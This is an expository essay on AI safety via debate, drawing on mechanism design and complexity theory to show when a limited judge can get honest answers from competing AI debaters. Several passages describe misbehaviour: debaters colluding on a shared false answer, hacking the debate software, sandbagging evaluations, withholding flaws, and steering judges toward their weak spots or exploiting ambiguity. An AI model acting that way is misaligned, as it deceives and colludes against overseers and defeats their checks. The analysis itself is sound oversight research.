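Other mechanisms that rely only on words fail as well. Let *m* be everything the debaters write, *g*(*m*) the answer the judge adopts, and *w*(*m*) the claimant's chance of winning. If the judge can check nothing, *g* and *w* depend only on *m*. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium in state *s* if neither debater could improve their chance of winning by writing something else. That condition does not involve *s*, so the same pairs are equilibria in any other state *s′* and lead to the same answers. Full implementation requires all of these equilibria to produce *f*(*s*) in state *s* and *f*(*s′*) in state *s′*, so *f*(*s*) must equal *f*(*s′*). The judge can therefore fully implement only a rule that gives the same answer in every state.

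Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, make this argument about mechanisms in general. Subgame perfection does not help, because a threat that is empty in one state is empty in every state. Kartik and Tercieux (2011), in *Implementation with Evidence*, add that virtual implementation also fails, as do the other refinements of Nash equilibrium that economists have used to get around Maskin's theorem.

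Partial implementation is still possible, but it is a very weak guarantee. If the judge adopts the claimant's answer and then tosses a coin to decide who wins, nothing either debater writes affects their chances of winning, so telling the truth and telling any lie are both equilibria.

The judge's check removes the obstacle. If the judge can tell whether the last claim is true, a claimant who ends up defending "two primes from 6 to 10" wins if there are two and loses if there is one. (Arithmetic rules out the first case, but the judge doesn't know that before checking.) The claimant wants to win in both cases, but the same claim now wins in only one. The check therefore replaces the preference reversal in the sale, where each move led to the same result in either state but the buyer's ranking of the results changed.

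Moore and Repullo needed a chain of outcomes leading from the disputed one to a pair that somebody ranks differently in the two states. Debate similarly needs a chain of claims leading from the disputed answer to a claim on which the judge would rule differently in the two states. If the chain never reaches such a claim, extra rounds achieve nothing. The judge can make mistakes, because a ruling that only tends to favour the truth still makes the debaters' chances of winning depend on the state.

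### Evidence in place of preferences

Economists study such mechanisms under the name "implementation with evidence". Ben-Porath and Lipman's first example is a personal injury trial in which the judge wants to set compensation equal to the damage but doesn't know the amount. Whatever the damage, the plaintiff wants to receive more and the defendant wants to pay less, so their preferences, like those of debaters, don't depend on the true state.

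In the model, the state determines what each party can prove. *M*ᵢ(*s*) is the set of facts that party *i* can prove in state *s*. No party can prove a falsehood, but a party may withhold a proof. For example, someone who can play the piano can prove it by playing a piece, but someone who can't play has no way to prove that, because a pianist could make the same random noises.

The central condition is measurability. A rule *f* is measurable if, whenever *f*(*s*) differs from *f*(*s′*), at least one party has different evidence available in the two states:

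*f*(*s*) ≠ *f*(*s′*) implies *M*ᵢ(*s*) ≠ *M*ᵢ(*s′*) for some party *i*.

When preferences are the same in every state, no mechanism can fully implement a rule that fails this measurability condition. Ben-Porath and Lipman prove that the condition is also sufficient, whatever the preferences, if the planner can impose large payments and a boundedness condition holds. The mechanism needs only two parties, who move in turn, and the payments never occur in equilibrium. The planner also needs to know very little about what the parties want, which would be useful with AI systems whose goals nobody has been able to verify.

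An argument that the judge can check is evidence in this sense. A debater can write that 6 = 2 × 3, 8 = 2 × 4, 9 = 3 × 3 and 10 = 2 × 5 only because none of these numbers is prime. Some debates use harder evidence. In a game that Irving and colleagues propose, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge cannot see, and each may reveal only one pixel. If one debater lies about a pixel's colour, the other can reveal that pixel and win, so a debater who leaves it hidden is in effect admitting that the description is true. The pixel deters false claims even if neither debater reveals it, as the load test did for the engineers.

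A planner cannot force people to hand over evidence, because punishing those who withhold it would also punish those who have none. Kartik and Tercieux find that some ability to reward people for providing hard evidence is necessary, and in debate the prize for winning provides that reward. Their main positive result assumes at least three parties, at least two of whom always prefer some other outcome to the one the planner has chosen. Debate does not meet these conditions, because it has only two parties and the winner prefers no other outcome. But the conditions are sufficient for implementation, not necessary, so failing to meet them does not rule debate out.

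Kartik and Tercieux also find that when preferences never reverse, evidence that distinguishes pairs of states may not be enough, because it has to distinguish some states from whole groups of others. Suppose the bridge may have a cracked pier or a cracked deck, and the claimant has time to show the judge only the pier or only the deck. If the bridge is sound, he can rule out either defect but not both.

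A challenge stage gets around this limit. The challenger names the pier or the deck, and the claimant shows the judge that part. He can answer either challenge if the bridge is sound, but if the pier is cracked, she names the pier and he has no answer. The claimant learns from the challenge which piece of evidence to use the judge's limited time on. Ben-Porath and Lipman call evidence "normal" when a party can always present all of it, so time and effort impose no real limit. A debater with 250 characters is far from able to do that, so the choice of what to challenge matters much more.

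Their results still hold if parties can forge evidence, as long as forgery has some cost, however small. A convincing false argument is the nearest thing to a forgery in debate, and it is unclear whether producing one costs a trained system any more than producing a sound one. If it doesn't, and the judge cannot tell the two apart, the judge again has only the debaters' words to rely on.

### What zero-sum payoffs settle and what they rule out

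Debate also differs from the sale in being zero-sum. A classical result says that all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value. Let *u*(*σ*, *τ*) be the first debater's chance of winning when the debaters use strategies *σ* and *τ*, and suppose that (*σ*, *τ*) and (*σ′*, *τ′*) are both equilibria. Then

*u*(*σ*, *τ*) ≥ *u*(*σ′*, *τ*) ≥ *u*(*σ′*, *τ′*).

The first inequality holds because *σ* is a best reply to *τ*. The second holds because *τ′* is a best reply to *σ′* for the other debater, who minimizes *u*. Swapping the two equilibria gives the reverse inequalities, so the two values are equal.

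This prevents debaters from settling on an equilibrium that both of them prefer, but it doesn't determine which answer they give, since both may give the same one. Suppose the possible answers are the truth, a crude falsehood and a subtle falsehood. The judge prefers either of the other two to the crude falsehood 90% of the time but can't tell the subtle falsehood from the truth. Each debater then wins half the time whether both tell the truth or both state the subtle falsehood, and in neither case could either debater do better by switching answers. Both are therefore equilibria with the same value, and a developer who looked only at win rates couldn't tell them apart.

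If the judge preferred the truth to the subtle falsehood even 51% of the time, the bad equilibrium would disappear, because a debater could raise their chance of winning from 50% to 51% by switching to the truth. *Writeup* states more generally that optimal play is honest if the judge favours honesty more than half the time against every dishonest strategy. In a symmetric debate this gives full implementation, because any strategy that sometimes lies would lose more than half its games to an honest opponent. For the same reason, it doesn't matter how the judge rules when both sides are lying, though it may matter in training. The team worried that a system that is not yet completely honest might get no reward for becoming somewhat less dishonest.

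Zero-sum payoffs also rule out collecting fines from both sides, as Moore and Repullo's planner does after a false challenge. Whatever the claimant pays goes to the challenger, so fining the claimant a fixed amount after every challenge would reward the challenger for disputing true reports. The penalty must therefore depend on the ruling, which gives both debaters a reason to influence the ruling by any means they can.

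In a zero-sum debate, the designer also cannot threaten both debaters with an outcome they dislike, as the general two-party mechanism does when their reports conflict. This matters because a dishonest debater who expects to lose may try to confuse matters and force a draw. Fining both debaters for a draw would remove that incentive, but the debate would no longer be zero-sum.

In return, a challenger always has a motive to expose a lie, because she gains when the claimant loses. Unlike in the bridge case, the court doesn't need to pay her separately.

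Scoring a debate only as a win or loss also causes a problem when one debater is behind. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a losing player starts risky fights because losing by a large margin is no worse than losing by a small one. A losing debater may likewise try misleading arguments that have a small chance of working. Irving and colleagues suggest letting the judge give one debater a score *a* between −1 and 1 and the other −*a*. The game stays zero-sum, but the size of a loss now matters, so a losing debater has a reason to avoid gambles that lower its average score.

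### When debaters have goals of their own

Economists designing a mechanism take people's preferences as given and choose the outcomes. The designer of an AI debate instead chooses the debaters' payoffs, but only as rewards used in training, and the trained system may end up pursuing something else. Bergemann and colleagues model this by adding the designer's reward to a payoff that the agent already has and the designer doesn't know.

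Even a small payoff of this kind can make a debate no longer zero-sum, although the rewards for winning and losing still sum to zero. Suppose each debater gets *K* for winning and −*K* for losing, but both also gain *B* if the judge adopts a particular false answer. If both argue for that answer, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of *B*. A debater who switches to the truth and convinces the judge gets *K* but not *B*. When *B* exceeds *K*, neither has a reason to switch, so both arguing for the false answer is an equilibrium.

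Raising *K* would solve this in theory, but training with a larger *K* does not necessarily make the debaters want to win proportionately more. The debaters may also be copies of one system, in which case they would probably share any other goals it has.

Irving and colleagues anticipated some of this. They considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected the idea because nobody can define honesty in advance and the pair could agree on consistent lies. They also imagined a debater hacking the software that runs the debate so that both sides win every time. The opponent could win the current debate by reporting the attempt, but has a reason to do so only while that win is worth more than what the hack offers.

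Systems may also misreport what they can do. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, capabilities are hard evidence because agents can hide them but not fake them, as with the ability to play the piano. So to get truthful reports, the designer only has to ensure that no system gains by appearing weaker than it is.

One of their examples applies this to sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in an evaluation). The right action is a number between 0 and 1, and the AI system's preferred action is higher by an amount called its bias. The designer caps the system's action based on the capability it has demonstrated. Systems report truthfully only if the cap never falls as demonstrated capability rises.

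Suppose bias grows with capability *c* and equals 0.4*c* − 0.1. The designer would like to cap a system of capability 1 at 0.70 and a system of capability 0.75 at 0.75. The stronger system would then pose as the weaker one to get the looser cap, so evaluations don't help the designer, and a single cap for all systems does just as well. If more capable systems are instead less biased, the ideal caps rise with capability, and the designer does as well as if she knew the truth from the start.

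A debater acting as challenger can sandbag too, by noticing a flaw and not pointing it out. Rewarding successful objections encourages it to speak up, unless it gains something it values more by staying silent.

These results concern partial implementation, in which the planner needs only one good equilibrium. Bergemann and colleagues prove a version of the revelation principle, the standard result that such a planner can replace a more elaborate mechanism with direct, honest reports. If one good equilibrium were enough, most stages of a debate would be unnecessary. Those stages are useful for eliminating bad equilibria and for reducing a dispute to a claim small enough for the judge to check.

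Another example in the paper shows how much partial implementation leaves open. Two agents each receive a signal, "high" or "low". In the good state, both signals are high, and in the bad state, exactly one is. The states are equally likely, and the human wants both agents to act in the good state and neither to act in the bad one. The designer scores each agent's report by how well it predicts the other's.

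| An agent's report | Score if the other reports "high" | Score if the other reports "low" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "High" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "Low" | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, telling the truth raises an agent's expected score by 2/9 whichever signal it has received. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and the human always gets the right result. But the agents are also in equilibrium if one always reports "high" and the other always reports "low", although these reports contain no information. Switching would lower the first agent's score from 1/9 to −1 and the second's from 1 to 7/9. The designer always concludes that the state is bad, so neither agent ever acts, and the human gets the wrong result half the time.

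Bergemann and colleagues leave full implementation for future work, but they think it could also deter collusion. They give one example with a unique equilibrium. Two agents each choose a number that should match the state, and their biases pull in opposite directions along a curve that the designer knows. The designer pays rewards that leave a small disagreement in equilibrium, and the size of that disagreement reveals both biases and lets the rewards cancel them. If the biases are 2 and −2, for instance, one agent can end up only 0.2 above the state and the other only 0.2 below, and the designer can make these errors smaller still. Simply penalizing disagreement would not be enough, because both agents might choose the same wrong number, much as the engineers could both say "safe".

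In this example, the agents' choices track the state even though the designer never observes it. This is consistent with the argument that words alone can implement only a constant answer, because the agents care how close their numbers are to the state, so their preferences change when it does. If debaters want only to win, their preferences can change with the state only through the judge.

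## What a judge with little time can settle

A judge needs a debate only when they cannot check everything themselves. Economists and complexity theorists have both studied bounded judges, who can hear or check only a small part of what the debaters know. The two fields reach very different conclusions about how much these judges can settle, mainly because their models differ in what the debaters are allowed to say.

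### Five facts and time for two

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study a deliberately small case in *Debates and Decisions*, and one of their illustrations is a choice between two television channels. For each weekday, an expert has reported which channel has the better programmes. Two advocates have read all five reports, but the judge has read none. The judge wants to choose the channel that is better on at least three days, but one advocate always argues for channel A and the other for channel B. Each advocate can show the judge any report that favours his or her channel but cannot forge one. The judge has time for only two reports.

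Each of the five days can favor either channel, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible states. Glazer and Rubinstein score each set of rules by the number of states in which the wrong channel wins.

When only A's advocate speaks, a rule that lets A win with any two favourable reports makes the judge wrong in all ten states where A is better on exactly two days. A better rule requires two favourable reports from the same group of days, either Monday to Wednesday or Thursday and Friday. If A is better on at least three days, two of them must fall in the same group, so A always wins when it should. A wins wrongly only when it is better on exactly two days and both are in the same group, which happens in four states. No other rule for a single speaker is wrong in fewer states.

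Letting both advocates show one report at the same time is slightly worse, with a minimum of five mistakes. One rule that achieves this minimum has ten states in which each channel wins half the time, and each of those states counts as half a mistake.

The best arrangement is for A's advocate to show one report and B's advocate to reply with one. One optimal rule is as follows.

| A's advocate shows | B's advocate wins only if she replies with |
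| --- | --- |
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

A's advocate wins if he can open with a day to which B's advocate has no winning reply. This gives the wrong result in three states. A wrongly wins when its only good days are Monday and Tuesday, or Wednesday and Thursday, and wrongly loses when its good days are Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

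Under the rule in the table, A wins if A's advocate shows Monday and B's advocate replies with Wednesday, and also if A's advocate shows Wednesday and B's replies with Monday. The day raised first decides the outcome, even though the judge hears about the same two days in both cases and every report is worth the same. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains a pair like this.

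This is because the judge can also infer from a reply which replies the advocate could not make. In the equilibrium that Glazer and Rubinstein describe, B's advocate gives a winning reply if she has one, and otherwise shows her earliest favourable day. Suppose A's advocate opens with Monday. If B's advocate answers with Wednesday, she cannot have had Tuesday, so A is better on Monday and Tuesday and has a 75% chance of winning at least one of the two remaining days, which would make it the better channel. If she answers with Thursday or Friday, the chance that A is better is 100%, and if she answers with Tuesday, it is only 20%.

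Ordinary listeners may reason in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine that an opponent had cited a report about Tuesday. Wednesday's and Thursday's reports both favoured the student's side, but there was time to cite only one in reply. About 69% chose Wednesday, although Thursday's report was just as informative. Glazer and Rubinstein regard this as suggestive and say the effect needs more experiments.

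The judge has to commit to the rule in advance. If the judge decides after hearing both reports, the table is still an equilibrium, but so is a natural alternative with seven mistakes. The judge must also be able to state the rule. If the five facts concern cities, and the rule can refer only to whether a city is in the Far East, the best rule for an argument and a reply makes seven mistakes. The single-speaker rule that makes four mistakes can be stated in those same terms, so a reply is useful only if the judge can describe which replies count.

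### Claims that nobody has to prove

Glazer and Rubinstein mention in passing a rule under which the judge reads at most one report and is right in all 32 states. A's advocate names three days on which he says A is better. B's advocate wins only if she can show that one of those days favours B. If A is better on at least three days, he names three of them and she can't refute him. If A is better on fewer than three, any list of three contains a false entry, and she shows the judge the report for that day.

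This is a small challenge mechanism with a claim, a challenge and a test. It does better than the table because A's advocate may assert something without proving it, just as a debater may describe a pixel that the opponent could reveal. Glazer and Rubinstein set the rule aside because they wanted to study how arguments answer one another, but the complexity theorists' results depend on allowing unproved claims of this kind.

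### What a chain of claims can reach

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class called P. If a debater may offer one statement for the judge to check, the judge can also answer questions in NP. For example, the judge can easily check a proposed school timetable for clashes, even though finding a timetable without clashes may be very hard.

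Now let an opponent reply with a statement *y*. The answer to question *q* is yes if the first debater has some *x* that the judge, *H*, accepts whatever the reply:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

The symbols ∃ and ∀ mean "there is some" and "for every". Each further statement adds another symbol to the front of the formula and lets debate settle harder questions. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

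In Go with a limited number of turns, a novice can learn whether the first player can force a win by watching two perfect players play a single game. The novice only has to check that the moves are legal and count the score. A computer could answer the same question by trying every possible game one after another, reusing the same memory, but that would take an astronomical amount of time.

The proof of the general theorem is short. Complexity theorists already knew that any PSPACE question can be rewritten as a formula in which ∃ and ∀ alternate. Such a formula describes exactly when the first debater can force a win. We can work out whether the formula is true by reasoning backwards from the last statement, as in the sale.

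The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the designer has chosen a judge to suit the problem. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect trainable systems to answer everything in PSPACE. They take it to show that the judge's limits need not be what holds debate back. Letting the debaters question separate copies of each other raises the theoretical limit further.

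### A million steps in twenty rounds

Halving the disputed range located the error in the count of primes, and it also works for a long computation. Suppose the claimant has run a program for 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps and reports what the computer's memory contained at the end. The challenger agrees about what the memory contained at the start, but has run the same program and got a different result.

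In each round, the claimant states what the memory contained halfway through the disputed stretch. The challenger then says which half she disputes. In the following example, the claimant made a false change at step 700,000 and ran the rest of the program correctly from there.

| Round | Disputed steps | Midpoint | Claimant's statement about the midpoint | Half that the challenger disputes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
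| 1 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 524,288 | True | Second |
| 2 | 524,289 to 1,048,576 | 786,432 | False | First |
| 3 | 524,289 to 786,432 | 655,360 | True | Second |
| 4 | 655,361 to 786,432 | 720,896 | False | First |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 to 700,000 | 699,999 | True | Second |

Only step 700,000 is left. The judge carries out that one step and finds that it does not give the result the claimant reported.

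A claimant cannot save a false claim by changing his story along the way. The disputed stretch always starts with correct contents and ends with incorrect ones. If his statement about the midpoint is false, the first half does too, and if the statement is true, the second half does, so the challenger can always choose a half that contains an error. If the claimant is honest, every statement he makes is true, and the last step will be correct whichever halves she picks. The procedure is therefore complete, because he can defend a true claim against any challenger, and sound, because she can defeat a false one.

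Irving and colleagues note that this works only for deterministic computations. If the program makes random choices, two correct runs can differ at the midpoint.

People who rent computing power have a similar problem, because they cannot easily tell whether a distant server has done the work. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) describes a method in which a client gives the same job to two or more servers and gets the right answer as long as at least one is honest, even if the client doesn't know which. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype called Quin for ordinary Windows programs, tested it on live cloud servers, and found it efficient for both the servers and the client. Refereeing between rival reports is therefore practical, at least when the dispute is about a computation and every step has a definite result.

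The guarantee depends on one server being honest, which leaves open why any server would be. *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption and lets both servers maximise their own payoffs, which makes refereed delegation a mechanism design problem. *Refereed Learning* (2025) keeps one honest party but changes the task to judging the quality of machine-learning models whose workings are hidden. A learner who can consult two competing experts, one of them honest, can do this much more accurately and efficiently than one working alone.

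### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a question as the fewest bits a judge can read, from the question and the debate together, and still be sure of ruling correctly.

Their main construction replaces the 20 rounds with a single challenge. The claimant writes down the output of every logic gate in the computation, and the challenger points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the pointer, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit with *s* gates, this takes

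log₂(*s*) + 3 bits,

or 23 bits for a circuit of 1,048,576 gates. Twenty of these bits say where the error is. In the halving procedure, the challenger's 20 choices of half convey the same information, so having fewer rounds does not reduce the judge's reading. It does mean that the claimant has to write out more than a million values at the start. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this technique cross-examination, although nobody questions a separate copy of a debater.

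The debaters can also apply this method to the judge's own reasoning. Suppose the judge would need a million logical operations to read a debate and decide who won. The claimant can write out those operations and let the challenger point to a mistake, so that the judge checks one operation instead of working out the ruling. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that a judge needs to read only a logarithmic amount to settle any question that efficient debate can settle. They also prove the converse, so these are exactly the questions that can be settled with logarithmic reading. The class is PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a modest reference table that depends only on the question's length.

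This is close to the best possible. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each position based on the bits already read, can reach at most 2^ℓ different positions across all the values those bits could take. If the answer depends on all *n* input bits, 2^ℓ must be at least *n*, so ℓ must be at least about 20 for a million bits. Random spot checks hardly help, because a judge who may be wrong a third of the time must still read at least log₂(*n*) − 3 bits, or about 17.

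Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit question needs only about 20 queries, however complex the computation. This is slightly optimistic because their upper bound depends on the size of the circuit that the debaters write out. If the judge's own ruling would take a trillion gates, the bound is about 43 queries, each reading one bit. That is still very little to read, but bits are a poor measure of human effort because a person must also understand what the bits point to. The debaters must also be able to write out the judge's ruling as a circuit, which they cannot do for a human judge or any other black box. Finally, the proofs assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the challenger can always find the faulty gate. A challenger with limited computing power cannot find the fault in an obfuscated argument.

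### Debaters who can only reveal facts

Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey reach much more pessimistic results in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* They describe the world as a long list of features. Each debater gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing *N* features each. The judge updates a prior belief based on these features, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

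If the right answer depends on no more than *N* features, the judge always reaches it, because either debater can reveal all of them. With one more relevant feature, the worst-case error is as large as possible. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all 11 of its piers are sound, each debater can show the judge 10, and the judge initially gives each pier a 10% chance of being sound. The honest debater shows 10 sound piers. The opponent shows none, because that would help the honest debater. The judge ends up only 10% confident that the bridge is safe, even though all 11 piers are sound.

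Some questions also make the judge switch sides repeatedly. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of features have the value 1. If the judge starts out nearly certain that every feature is 0, each 1 that a debater reveals makes the judge nearly certain of the opposite answer. A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an alarming fact that has an equally unlikely explanation. The honest debater then has to use a turn to give the explanation, or several turns if it has several parts.

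These failures follow largely from the rule that debaters can only reveal facts. A claim that all 11 piers are sound would settle the bridge case if the other side could challenge it, as such a claim did with the pier and the deck. The odd-or-even question is just as easy when a debater may claim totals for parts of the list. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bounds, a judge can then settle it for a list of a million bits by reading at most about 25 bits. Kovařík and Carey themselves say that the success of debate seems to depend critically on high-level claims, which commit a debater and which the other side can later show to be false.

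One proposed test for unreliable debates is to change the speaking order and see how much the judge's final belief changes. The judge does not need to know the right answer. In the model behind this test, the debater who speaks last usually has an advantage. If the judge's final belief would be 30% with one order and 70% with the other, any answer from 30% to 70% is optimal for the debaters. Whatever the truth is, at least one of those answers must be wrong by 20 percentage points or more, so a large change is a warning sign.

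The model gives more encouraging results when each fact is independent evidence. The order no longer matters, and each debater presents their strongest evidence. But the judge may still be badly misled about the total. Suppose one side has 20 facts that each double the odds in its favour, the other has three facts that each multiply the odds by four in its own favour, and each side can present only three. Starting from even odds, the judge ends at 8 to 1 against the first side. All the evidence together would put the odds at about 16,000 to 1 in its favour.

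The judge in this model takes every fact at face value and infers nothing from how the debaters chose it. Glazer and Rubinstein's judge does make such inferences. In effect, so does the politician in Heckett and Conitzer's minimum-wage example, who uses a random ranking of sets of four cases to pick the right side about 99.8% of the time.

If each economist also knows which cases the other can cite, a different rule raises the figure above 99.99%. The politician marks about 0.45% of all possible sets at random. A marked set beats an unmarked one, and he tosses a coin in advance to decide which set wins in each pair of marked sets. On average, the stronger side can submit about 162 marked sets and the weaker side about 0.3, so the weaker side usually has none. When it has one or two, the stronger side can almost always find a set that beats them all.

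As the stronger side's advantage grows, the error under this rule falls faster than any inverse power of the ratio between the two sides' options. Heckett and Conitzer prove that when the economists do not know each other's cases, no rule can in general make the error shrink faster than in inverse proportion to that ratio. Both rules depend on the stronger side's advantage, whereas one decisive fact is enough to settle a claim that the other side can challenge.

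A question may also be too large for the debate under any rules. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater should then be able to argue that nobody can settle it in the time available. Suppose a debate about a board game allows 100 moves and one debater claims the game will take longer. The two play on, with that debater trying to prolong the game and the other trying to win quickly. If the game ends within 100 moves, the claim was wrong. The judge must not accept such claims too easily, or debaters will make them about every question.

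### When the judge makes mistakes

So far, the judge has always ruled correctly on the last claim. Now suppose that the judge gets it wrong with probability ε. A challenger receives *W* if the ruling goes her way and loses *L* if it doesn't, and preparing the challenge costs her *c* in either case. Letting the report stand gives her 0. She gains by challenging a false report when

(1 − ε)*W* − ε*L* > *c*, or ε < (*W* − *c*)/(*W* + *L*).

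She also has to leave true reports alone, which requires

ε*W* − (1 − ε)*L* < *c*, or ε < (*L* + *c*)/(*W* + *L*).

With a cost of 1, the limits on the judge's error rate are as follows.

| Reward *W* | Penalty *L* | She challenges lies if ε is below | She accepts true reports if ε is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 10 | 45% | 55% |

The top row shows the payoffs of the repaired bridge game, with a fallible judge in place of the load test. Raising the reward to 10 gives the challenger more reason to expose lies, but also more reason to dispute true reports. If the judge errs 20% of the time, the challenger gains 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 on average from a false accusation. Adding a penalty of 10 solves this, because she then loses 7 on average from a false accusation but still gains 5 from challenging a lie.

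A zero-sum debate always has *W* = *L*. As the stakes grow relative to the cost of arguing, the permitted error rate approaches 50%, the same threshold that *Writeup* gives for honest play.

The risk of a wrong verdict is also lower when the judge rules only once, at the end of a long dispute. If a judge with a 5% error rate had to choose the faulty half in each of 20 rounds, the judge would have a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of getting every round right. In the halving procedure, the challenger makes those choices and the judge rules once, so the chance of a wrong verdict stays at 5%.

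More judges can reduce this further if their mistakes are independent. The table shows the chance that a majority is wrong on a claim where each judge has a 20% chance of error, and on a misleading claim where each has a 60% chance.

| Number of judges | Each wrong 20% of the time | Each wrong 60% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 10% | 65% |
| 5 | 6% | 68% |
| 11 | 1% | 75% |

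A majority vote helps when judges' mistakes are random, but when the judges all tend to get a claim wrong, adding more of them makes the wrong verdict more likely. If a claim fools every judge in the same way, adding judges makes no difference.

A judge's average error rate can be misleading, because a dishonest debater will steer the dispute towards the claims on which the judge is weakest. This happened in an experiment by Irving and colleagues, in which debaters revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier acting as judge. When the pixels were chosen at random, the classifier's errors were spread fairly widely over the digits. In the debates, successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. For a debate, ε has to be the error rate on the claims a skilled liar would choose.

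People also share weaknesses. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's beliefs. If a debater opens with a falsehood that most people accept, several judges may well be no better than one. Judges may also misapply the rules. A debater in this kind of debate needs to refute only one part of the opponent's argument, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for every point they leave unanswered. A judge used to competitive debate may see one part refuted and still be swayed by another that sounded convincing.

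Irving and colleagues suggest giving more weight to people who judge well, identified either by how often they agree with the majority or by separate tests. Measuring agreement with the majority can reveal careless judges. But if the majority shares a bias, this measure penalises judges who don't share it, so detecting bias requires tests whose answers are established independently of the majority.

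## Cross-examination: questioning copies that cannot coordinate

A claim with two meanings can mislead even an unbiased judge. In the debate about primes, the claimant ended up defending the claim that there are two primes "from 6 to 10", which has only one reading. In the original example in *Writeup*, the claimant instead writes "between 5 and 10". That range contains two primes (5 and 7) if it includes 5, but he has already counted 5 among the primes up to 5. If it excludes 5, it contains only 7. Either way, there are four primes up to 10, not the five he claims.

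He can escape by waiting for the objection before he settles on a meaning. If the challenger objects that the range contains only one prime, he says he was including 5. If she objects that he has counted 5 twice, he says he was excluding it.

The same trick works for any argument of the form "X is true, and X implies Y". The claimant needs X to be ambiguous between a true meaning that doesn't imply Y and a false one that does. In one of the OpenAI team's physics debates, a debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but water would spill only if the ice and air together displaced more, and they don't. The debater could defend the increase by meaning the ice alone, and the spill by meaning the ice and air together.

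The judge cannot simply rule against ambiguous arguments, because honest debaters limited to 250 characters are ambiguous too. An honest debater can try to explain the switch to the judge, but this uses scarce space, and the team found that it didn't work reliably.

### Asking a copy what it meant

The team's remedy was cross-examination, which has four steps:

1. The challenger picks something the claimant wrote earlier and asks about it in at most 200 characters.
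2. The organisers copy the claimant as he was just after writing it, so the copy has seen nothing that came later.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
4. The challenger may quote the question and answer to the judge in place of an argument.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the parts the debaters quote. When the debater is a language model, the organisers can easily make the copy by querying the same model again with the earlier messages removed from its context (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*).

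In the debate about primes, the challenger asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols <, > and =. The copy has no information about whether she will attack the count or the sum, so it can't pick the more convenient meaning.

| What the copy answers | What the challenger objects to |
| --- | --- |
| More than 5 and at most 10 | The range contains only one prime |
| At least 5 and at most 10 | The argument counts 5 twice |
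| Different copies give different answers | The claimant contradicts himself |

In the original example, the copy gives the first answer. If the claimant later says he meant to include 5, the challenger quotes the copy's answer. The claimant therefore has to commit to a meaning before he knows what she will attack, or risk a contradiction she can show the judge.

Answering at random doesn't help a dishonest debater much, because the rules let the challenger put the same question to about ten copies and choose which answer to quote. If each copy picks one of two meanings by tossing a coin, ten copies will produce both meanings 99.8% of the time. The same rule can also hurt an honest debater. If an honest copy has a 5% chance of giving a careless answer, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten answers will be careless, and the challenger can quote that one. The judge therefore needs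 to know how many times the challenger asked the question.

A dishonest debater may also refuse to give a clear answer. The team replied that a debater who does this cannot rely on the claim later, because the challenger can quote the refusal. They still thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method.

Human debaters can't be copied, so the team designed substitutes for questioning a copy. In one version, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can send the debate back to the round in question, where the opponent confirms the answer and the debate continues from there. This relies on good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

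The other version uses teams of two. The claimant's partner waits outside, then sees the debate only up to the disputed claim and answers the same question. The challenger's partner sees both answers and guesses which came from the partner who waited outside. A correct guess wins the debate for the challenger's team. The team that proposed this version had not tested it, and a reader of the post noticed a flaw. Even a blind guess is right half the time, so any debater with less than a 50% chance of winning should demand the test.

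### Why forgetful debaters extend the judge's reach

Ambiguity also limits debate in theory. In the halving procedure, the claimant states what a computer's memory contained halfway through the disputed steps. If the memory is too large for the judge to read, the claimant can only describe it loosely, and the description may fit exponentially many exact states. Some of these states may follow from the start of the computation and others may lead to the claimed result, even if none does both. The challenger then cannot say which half contains the error.

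Cross-examination removes this obstacle and extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, according to *Writeup*. NEXP resembles NP, except that the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long. For example, suppose a short rule determines which pairs of junctions are joined in a network of 2¹⁰⁰ junctions. The claimant says that the junctions can be coloured with three colours so that no two joined junctions match. The judge can use the rule to check whether any two junctions are joined, but could never read the whole colouring.

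The challenger names two joined junctions and asks for their colours. A single debater who answers both questions can say "red" for the first and "blue" for the second, whichever pair is named, even if the whole network has no valid colouring.

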